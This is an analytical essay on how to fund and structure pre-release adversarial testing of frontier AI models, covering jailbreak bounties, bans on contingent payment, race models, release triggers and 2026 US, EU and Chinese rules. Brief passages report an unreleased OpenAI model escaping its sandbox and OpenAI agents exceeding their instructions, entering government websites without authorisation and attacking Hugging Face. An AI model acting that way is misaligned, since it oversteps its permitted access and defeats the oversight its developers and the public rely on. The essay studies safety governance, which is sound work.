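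The purpose of the rewards is to measure how hard it is to make the model misbehave, since no test can prove that it never will. Suppose a reward of $10,000 attracts no successful attacks, but $100,000 attracts three within a month. A regulator would then know roughly what it costs to defeat the safeguards, which is more useful than knowing only that testers found three flaws. Rehse and colleagues add that a developer that has to pay the rewards will want to fix as many flaws as it can before the test begins.

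The organiser is the weak point because the developer commissions it. An organiser that wants to be hired again could recruit inexperienced attackers or set the rewards too low to interest good ones. The brief calls for an independent organiser, but it also suggests borrowing from financial auditing, in which companies pay their outside auditors. Having a regulator or pooled fund appoint the organiser would solve this problem without changing the rest of the design.

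Developers already pay people to find flaws through bug bounties, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. In an earlier programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard against chemical and biological weapons requests, but 183 people failed to find one in more than 3,000 hours of trying. In February 2025, the company opened a later version to the public as an eight-level challenge. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

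The 339 participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours on it, so Anthropic paid around $15 per hour of attack, a tenth of the lowest wage assumed in the budget above. Bounties are cheap because most participants earn nothing. For the same reason, a specialist who needs a reliable income may prefer a contract. A bounty therefore works better as a supplement to a hired team than as a replacement, especially for dangers that only a few experts can judge.

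### What a ban on contingent payment would catch

Many people agree that testers' pay shouldn't depend on their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this position, as does AEF-1, a standard from a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. The rule prohibits a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but read literally, it could also prohibit bug bounties, the ZEW design and the accuracy pay that seemed to help in Gujarat.

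| Payment | When the tester earns more | Does a literal ban stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a clean report | When it finds nothing serious | Yes |
| Bounty | When it finds a flaw | Yes |
| Accuracy pay | When its report agrees with a back-check | Probably |
| Flat fee, with a chance of more work | When the developer likes the report | No |

A literal ban would therefore stop two useful kinds of payment and allow a harmful one. It could also allow a flat fee that is due only after the developer "accepts" the final report, so the developer could withhold the money until it liked the wording.

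A better rule would forbid any payment that grows when the results favour the developer, and would count future contracts as payment. It could still allow rewards for finding flaws and for accuracy, as long as someone other than the developer decides who has earned them. Otherwise, a developer could refuse to pay a bounty by insisting that the flaw was trivial.

Bounties also create problems. A tester might split one flaw into five small ones, or save a discovery until the reward rises. An employee of the developer might tell a friend where to look. A tester paid only for flaws has little reason to document failed attacks carefully, although a regulator needs that record to judge how thorough the test was. A flat fee for the work plus a smaller bounty for each confirmed flaw would reduce these problems.

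That mixture won't do much to keep a firm honest if it needs the developer's next contract. The firm in the first example expected to lose $800,000 a year by calling its finding serious, so a $20,000 bounty would hardly change its decision. Bounties work better for outsiders who expect no other income from the developer.

It makes sense to pay attackers partly by results, because they produce evidence that others can check, such as a prompt that works. The lead auditor weighs all the evidence and judges whether the model's risk is acceptable. Nobody can easily confirm that judgement, so it makes sense to pay the auditor a flat fee.

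### Licences or an open market

These questions became more urgent in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers but let them certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress that would license evaluators. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who warns that evaluators will inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

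The evidence from other fields mostly supports Bullock. Gujarat's auditors sold their reports for less than an honest audit cost, New York's garages were more lenient when they had competitors nearby, and some European device certifiers advertised themselves as cheap and fast. But all of these testers had official approval. Licensing can keep out unskilled testers, but it does little to reduce a skilled tester's wish to please whoever hires it.

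There is also a reasonable case for an open market. The field is small, and a slow licensing system could shut out the university group or start-up with the best new method of attack. A regulator that wrote detailed requirements today might force everyone to keep using tests that new models easily pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours accreditation, but it argues that a large and varied pool of auditors encourages innovation and limits the damage from one organisation's mistake. Reputation may also help a little. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupted market.

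That premium was too small to keep most of the market honest. Reputation would probably be a stronger incentive in AI if buyers and insurers could see how often each tester had missed a serious flaw. But a developer that mainly wants permission to release its model might use the same record to choose the tester that had missed the most.

An open market is much safer if developers can't choose their testers. Any organisation could then qualify for the pool by finding enough planted flaws, even without a long history or a large staff. The assigning body could give more work to accurate testers, so testers would compete on accuracy. New members should face more back-checks at first because they have no record and, as New York's new garages showed, may be under the most pressure to win customers if developers ever regain the choice of tester.

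## How cost and delay affect release decisions and competition

Random assignment of testers and repeat tests can keep testers honest, but they don't ensure that a developer allows enough testing. Where no law requires testing, a developer can skip it or allow one week when testers need five. A leading developer's choice depends much more on the delay than on the testers' fees.

### When a developer will test by choice

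A developer that considers only its own finances will pay for a test if

**T + D < p × b × H**

- **T** is the price of the test.
- **D** is the cost of delay, meaning the profit the developer loses by releasing later, including profit from customers who go to a rival.
- **p** is the chance that the test finds a serious flaw, which the developer then fixes.
- **H** is the total harm that the flaw would otherwise have caused.
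- **b** is the share of that harm that the developer would bear itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions.

Anthropic has published enough to estimate D roughly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, or $6.75 billion a month. Anthropic gets this figure by projecting about four weeks of sales over a full year, using internal data that no outsider has verified. Delaying a new model by a month would cost Anthropic far less than a month's revenue, because customers would keep paying for the old ones.

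If the new model raised revenue by 5% and Anthropic kept 40% of the extra money after paying for computing, a month's wait would cost $135 million in profit, more than 30 times the high estimate of $4.3 million for a test. The 40% is roughly the share of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue that Anthropic had left after paying for computing, including training. The 5% is a guess, but at the same margin, a month's wait would cost more than the test if the model raised revenue by more than 0.16%.

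Customers seem to care who has the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to consider whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases.

Suppose also that the test has a 2% chance of leading the developer to fix a flaw that would have done $20 billion of damage, and that the developer would have borne 10% of that damage. The test then prevents $400 million of expected damage, but only $40 million of that is the developer's share. The test and the month's wait together cost the developer $139 million, so it skips the test.

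If a donor or a government paid the testers, the developer would still skip the test, because its cost would fall only to $135 million. It would run the test if the wait were shorter than about eight days, or if a liability law made it bear at least 35% of the harm. Only the delay that testing adds to the release counts toward this cost. If the developer needs three weeks anyway to prepare its servers and documentation, a five-week test delays the release by two weeks, which costs about $62 million. That is less than half the cost of a full month's delay, but still too much for this developer.

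The developer's estimate of D also differs from the public's. If a customer switches to a rival with a similar product, the developer loses a sale but the customer loses little. The public mainly loses the benefit of having the better model a month sooner, which could be large if the model would help doctors and small if it would write slightly better emails. A developer can therefore overestimate the losses from delay as well as underestimate the harm.

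### Two rivals and a common wait

Suppose two similar developers have each finished a model, and testing it would take a month and cost $4 million. If both test before release, each loses $20 million because its sales start later. If only one tests, it loses that $20 million and another $115 million in profit, which its rival gains. Releasing an untested model costs its developer $40 million in expected harm. The table shows one developer's result, compared with releasing a safe model immediately.

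| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | –$24 million | –$139 million |
| **Developer skips the test** | +$75 million | –$40 million |

The developer is $99 million better off skipping the test, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both skip it and each loses $40 million, instead of the $24 million each would have lost if both had tested. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

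Now suppose the law makes every developer hold a finished model for a month. Neither developer can win customers by skipping the test, so skipping it saves $4 million but costs $40 million. Both will test, even if the law requires only the wait. A developer that finishes two months ahead of its rival still releases two months ahead.

A required wait works only if it covers nearly everyone who could take the customers. If a third developer were exempt and took more than $16 million in profit from each of the other two, both would be better off with no rule. A wait also isn't enough if the developer would bear almost none of the harm. If b were 0.5% instead of 10%, the test would save the developer only $2 million, so it would wait the month without testing. The law would then have to require the test as well.

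Developers might keep testing without a law that requires it, since they release models several times a year and each could agree to test as long as the others did. But each would need to see how thoroughly the others had tested, and a short entry in a system card wouldn't show that.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a more general model in which each team decides how much safety to give up. It rests on strong assumptions:

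- A number of teams, n, race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest value of c – s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 – e. The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

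In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ from the cut. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, they keep total safety.

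With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take no risks.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. For the two teams with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would keep a safety level of 0.2, because if it were more careful, the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own safety and overtake.

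These percentages are not forecasts, because AI companies share a market for years instead of winning it once, and a disaster may hurt the company that caused it more than its rivals. A few weeks of testing is a small part of the work on a new model, which corresponds to a high µ and a safer race. But when the leading models are only weeks apart, even a short test can change who releases first, and the public-information version suggests that a narrow lead is dangerous.

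The model also gives a reason for a common minimum standard. A rule that held every team at a safety level of 0.9 would cut the chance of disaster to 10%. It wouldn't change who won, because it would lower every team's score by the same amount.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). City AM attributed the cut to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

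That fits the two-rival example, but competition may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also moving toward automated tests that could keep up with models it updated without full retraining. Testing time didn't keep shrinking either, since the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 in 2026 had about five weeks.

OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety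 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The argument for such a clause is sensible, since withholding a dangerous ability from one model protects fewer people if criminals can already get it from a rival's. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and if several developers had similar clauses, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all of them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 when, according to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's view that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise, according to a passage of the new policy quoted by PC Gamer, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The version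 in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's argument applies more strongly to a long pause than to a test. A company that stopped training for a year could lose its place among the leaders, and with it most of its influence over how others behave, but one that waits five weeks for testers will probably still be a leader when they finish.

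A developer will sometimes delay its work even when its competitors don't, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August, it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, it paused training again and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

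These decisions don't necessarily contradict the rule. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay. Another incident would have hurt OpenAI itself more than usual, which means a higher b in the rule. OpenAI may also have been concerned for the public, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

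### The June 2026 withdrawal

A US government order in June 2026 shows how government intervention can delay access to AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, because officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak them. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

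Anthropic kept growing despite the almost three-week shutdown of its two best models. Its run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

Nobody can tell from the episode what the delay cost, though. At the May rate, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If the shutdown cost it 5% of that, it lost about $120 million, a large sum compared with the price of a test. But Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, so nobody could spot a loss of that size in its accounts.

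Anthropic's experience was also a poor test of waiting while a rival goes ahead. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so for part of that time most customers couldn't switch to OpenAI's newest model either. The situation may therefore have been closer to both companies waiting. But it was worse than a delayed release in one way, because customers had already built the models into their work and lost them without warning.

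Anthropic told investors that similar orders could follow and could seriously damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't tell from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks another order is. But the threat gives developers a new reason to test early, because a developer would bear the whole cost of a shutdown. When its models returned, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It is unclear whether that promise brought the models back sooner. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

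### What happens if only a release triggers the test

A scheme that charges developers or tests their models only at release gives them reasons to rearrange their releases.

While a model waits for its test, its developer can still use it internally to write code and run experiments. This lowers the cost of the delay, but it leaves an untested model running on the company's own systems for longer. OpenAI's agents were running on its own systems when they attacked Hugging Face. The governance framework OpenAI adopted in May 2026 covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. A scheme could close this gap by requiring some of the tests before staff use a model widely.

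If a new test is required only when an update raises a model's score on some measure by more than 10%, a developer can release three updates that each raise it by 4%, for a total of 12.5%, without a test. To prevent this, the rule should measure the change since the last full test instead of since the last update.

Developers often stage access to a new system, starting with a small group of trusted customers. This can help them find flaws while few people are exposed, and it reduces the cost of delay because sales begin before the test ends. But a preview can also be a large business. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over the past year, so a preview for them alone would reach customers who together brought in at least $2.5 billion. If only general release triggered the test, a developer could leave the preview running for months. Limiting the preview's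 length or number of customers would help prevent this.

A developer is unlikely to give up the American or European market to save a few million dollars on testing, but it might launch first in a country that doesn't require a test. A country that does require one can block access to a hosted model until the test is finished, but it can do little about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because copies will cross the border within hours. Foreign rivals may also gain. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but the earlier example of the exempt rival shows why it can be right.

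### Small and open-weight developers

As with toys, a fixed testing bill burdens small companies most. The table uses the earlier budget to compare a company with Anthropic's run-rate revenue to one with revenue of $50 million a year. The last row assumes one new model, plus three later versions that each cost $3.4 million to test.

| Cost of testing | Share of $81 billion | Share of $50 million |
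|---|---|---|
| One test, low estimate ($364,000) | 0.0004% | 0.7% |
| One test, high estimate ($4.3 million) | 0.005% | 8.6% |
| Four versions in a year, high estimate ($14.5 million) | 0.02% | 29% |

If a new model would raise the small company's revenue by 5% too, and it also kept 40% of the extra money, a month's delay would cost it about $83,000, less than the cheapest test. The small company would therefore gain most from help with the testers' bill, while the large company would gain most from a shorter or shared wait. A start-up with nothing else to sell is an exception, because it may have to pay its staff for an extra month before any money comes in. With 50 employees at $25,000 a month each, that would cost $1.25 million.

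Developers that release their weights for anyone to download are harder to fit into a payment scheme. Some earn very little from their models, and because other people run the copies, the developer may bear only a small part of any harm. Both give it little reason to pay for testing. Yet testing before release matters more for these models, because nobody can recall them. Users can also train the safeguards away, so testers need to find out what the model can do without them.

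After a model is released, thousands of people may publish modified versions of it. Charging each of them for a full test would end most of this work, including harmless changes such as adding a language. It would make more sense to test the original model thoroughly, using pooled or public money if its developer is small, and to require another test only for modifications that add dangerous abilities.

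Some critics suspect that large developers support costly rules to keep out smaller rivals. The large developers' proposals mostly don't fit this theory. Anthropic's proposal would exempt companies below a certain size, and the draft bill it circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves, which should make assessments cheaper. The motive is still plausible. At a 40% margin, a developer would recover a $14.5 million testing cost by keeping out a rival that would otherwise take $36 million a year in sales, which is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue.

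The risk may come later, from the standards large companies set by example. If courts or regulators treated Anthropic's $200-million-a-year partnership with Accenture as normal practice, no small developer could match it. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to check which companies a rule covers and whether small ones can get help paying for testing.

### Agreed limits on capability

Developers could also share the delay by agreeing on when to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass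 each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that one purpose is to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports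 that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

Under Pachocki's plan, a developer would pause at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Like a common waiting period, this would stop rivals from racing past a careful company, but the wait would have no fixed length. A developer that improved its monitoring faster could move on sooner, so companies would have a commercial reason to invest in safety, but also to claim the milestone before reaching it. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check, where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it. An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also need government approval to be legal under competition law.

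Under a shared limit, the leading company loses its advantage while it waits, because companies that are behind can keep improving until they reach the limit. This may be one reason a leader would hesitate to agree to one. Some people object that any pause would favour the company already ahead, which would be true if every company had to stop where it was.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In an example The Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures,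 two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. If companies agreed to limit only the loss, Kaplan expects they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

If an outside body held a fixed set of test texts, the scores would be easier to compare. The body would have to keep the texts secret so that nobody could train on them, and someone would have to pay for it. Kaplan raises the possibility of outside checks, including by evaluators who work inside the companies. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But companies can't keep to a shared limit unless they can see where the others are.

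Even a well-measured limit on perplexity would only partly slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that models with downloadable weights improved about 52% as fast at constant perplexity as the best models of that type did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would still have better models to test and release every few months, so the limit couldn't replace a common waiting period.

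## Writing payment rules into a mandated evaluation

A common waiting period would have to be set by law, and no American law yet requires developers to delay a release for adversarial testing. The laws that states passed in 2026 require less, mostly a yearly check that a developer is following its own safety plan, and they let the developer hire and pay the reviewer.

### The American texts

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538, originally SB 315) requires audits from 2028. California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California in 2027.

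Congress has passed nothing comparable. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties proposed in July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

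Anthropic's leaked draft is even further from becoming law. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with no sponsor and blanks or brackets where the penalties and budget should be. A company spokesperson defended its "sensible policies", according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026). But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

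| Text | What the reviewer checks | When | Who pays | Who chooses | Ban on contingent payment | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (law) | Compliance with the act | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Yes | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| California SB 813 (law) | Risks of an AI system | When a company asks | Company under review | Company under review | Yes | Nobody has to take part |
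| California AB 1405 (law) | Compliance with state law | From 2029, when another law or a client calls for an audit | Client pays the auditor; auditor pays the register | Client | Not expressly | Anyone who sells such audits |
| FRONTIER, section 4 (bill) | Compliance with the developer's safety plan | Yearly | Developer | Developer | Yes | Over 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
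| FRONTIER, section 5 (bill) | Whether the safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | Not stated | Developer, from licensed IVOs | No | Over 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Anthropic's draft | Catastrophic risks | Every 180 days | Developer | Developer | Yes | Over 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test |

None of these texts requires anyone to attack a model before release. The Illinois audit and FRONTIER's section 4 check compliance. Reviewers under FRONTIER's section 5 and Anthropic's draft have to judge the risk itself, so they might well use red teaming, but their reviews are not timed to releases. If a developer gets its report in January and releases a new model in February, the next regular report could come five months after the release.

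Anthropic's public proposal from June divided the work similarly. Developers would test their own models, and at least one independent evaluator would review the findings, according to Quartz. A review costs much less than a second round of adversarial testing, but the reviewer starts from what the developer's testers found.

### What an audit buys in Illinois and California

The Illinois act requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, which it calls a frontier AI framework, and to describe how it uses outside testers. It sets no minimum amount of testing, so a compliance audit gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of outside red teaming before each release, and another promises outside testing whenever it sees a need. If the first stops after four weeks, its auditor will probably have to report a deviation, while the second can skip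 outside testing and still get a clean report.

The Illinois act also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but doesn't define "financial interest". It isn't clear whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would stop it from auditing the company.

Separately, from January 2027, large developers must pay the state's costs of administering the act, including any shortfall from earlier years. This money does not fund testing. Each developer owes a "pro rata share", another term the act does not define. If ten developers split $2 million in costs equally, each would pay $200,000, but the state could instead divide the costs in proportion to revenue.

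Assessments under California's SB 813 are voluntary. A company might still pay for one because a court can consider it as evidence if somebody later sues over harm from the system, though only a favourable report would help the company's defence.

The law allows an IVO to charge "reasonable market rates", but a market rate can be too low to pay for proper work. This happened with pollution audits in Gujarat, and it could happen with AI assessments if assessors compete in the same way. The state agency that will set the criteria by January 2028 could prevent this by publishing the number of hours a proper assessment needs.

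AB 1405 does more to separate testers from auditors. An auditor can't review its own work, so a firm that ran a developer's red-teaming programme probably couldn't also certify that programme. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking one during the audit.

The register may also be expensive. A California Legislature analysis of the bill's July 2025 version put the state's costs at $5 million to $10 million a year, and the fees may cover all reasonable costs. Split evenly among 50 registered auditors, that would be $100,000 to $200,000 each per year. The final law may cost less to run, and more auditors may register, but a flat fee near that size would drive out small nonprofits. Larger firms would pass it on to their clients.

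### The missing payment clause in FRONTIER

FRONTIER's section 4 copies the Illinois payment rule almost word for word. A developer may pay its auditor but may not tie the payment to the results. Section 5, which covers the more demanding review, requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO. This suggests that the developer pays, but the section has no payment clause, so it neither sets a fee nor repeats the ban on tying payment to results.

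The bill leaves the matter to regulations on conflicts of interest. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write them. The regulations would have to make IVOs disclose where their money comes from. The Under Secretary could license only organisations that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry.

That condition would be hard to meet in the likely market. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five companies in the top tier. An IVO that worked only for them would have at most about five clients, all of them AI companies. The official might refuse to license it or might accept a signed declaration of independence, depending on how strictly they apply the condition. The official could try routing the payments through a pool, but developers would probably challenge that in court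 because the bill authorizes fees only to cover the cost of the developer register.

Parts of section 5 are better than anything in the state laws. The IVO sends its report to the official and the developer at the same time. The official can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would allow back-checks. Developers must hire an IVO starting one year after the department licenses one with room for a client, so Congress would avoid the European mistake of requiring device certificates before enough certifiers existed. But a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for all five companies.

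The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. The French courts had no such limit when they held TÜV Rheinland liable for the PIP implants. FRONTIER's main penalty for a careless IVO is the loss of its licence, but an official with only two or three IVOs to rely on would hesitate to revoke one.

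FRONTIER also lacks public funding. The June discussion draft that preceded it would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would pay for 23 tests a year at the high estimate. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the new bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists no such sum, but it does list an annual report by Congress's audit office on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

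Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness. It specifies who pays, but Hashim notes that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. If a flat fee led to lenient reports, only Congress could change the rules.

### Rules that do reach a model before release

The EU goes further than any of these texts. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing themselves. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone suitable.

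The Code sets no fee, and the developer normally pays the evaluators because it appoints them. Without a set fee, the second exemption has a loophole. A developer could offer $50,000 for work that costs at least $364,000, get no replies and proceed on its own. Requiring the offer to cover a published number of expert hours would close this loophole.

China requires a security assessment before the launch of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider pays, whether it does the assessment itself or hires someone else. Officials may then run their own checks, presumably at public expense. The assessment relies heavily on fixed banks of questions about banned content, so it is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming.

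President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Government staff do the reviewing, so taxpayers presumably cover most of the cost, while the developer pays for the people who help the reviewers. A voluntary review can't make every developer wait equally long, because a developer in a hurry can decline.

OpenAI proposed the compulsory federal evaluation discussed earlier as part of a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the framework's duties, though presented like a list, form a sequence because the main requirements depend on things that have to exist first. For example, the agency needs money before it can hire testers, and the testers need months of preparation before they can realistically meet a deadline.

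### Who the thresholds catch

Under the Illinois act and FRONTIER, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Anthropic's draft and the EU set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that.

Illinois, FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft all count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is over the higher threshold, although neither stage is on its own. This stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting up the training. But the definitions don't mention the computing another model used to write the training data, and that data can be a large part of what makes a small model good.

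The higher threshold already looks out of date. Kaplan wrote in his December post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If his figures include reinforcement learning, those models aren't frontier models under the Illinois act or FRONTIER. Anthropic would still need a yearly audit if one of its models were above the threshold and the company met the financial tests. But the safety plan has to cover only its frontier models, so the audit could leave out most of what the company sells.

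FRONTIER would make this hard to fix. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less computing each year to reach the same level of ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train now would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. The law would then no longer cover it, even though it would be no safer.

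The financial tests are meant to spare small companies. Illinois tests only revenue, which misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the June draft for the same gap and credits FRONTIER with fixing it by adding a spending test. The fix is only partial, because the audit requirement applies only to developers that meet both tests. A company that raised $3 billion, spent it all on training and earned $30 million in three years would have to file transparency and incident reports but would not need an audit.

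Spending is still the better basis for a fee. FRONTIER counts everything a developer and its affiliates pay for AI development, training, security and evaluation, however it is classified in their accounts. A fee based on that total would cover rented computing, which a levy on capital spending would miss.

### Industry objections

Software companies have resisted even the mild versions. The Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry lobby, opposed AB 1405 in a letter to the California Senate. Opponents of audit mandates usually argue that there is no agreed standard for a good AI audit, so auditors will charge a lot to apply standards they made up.

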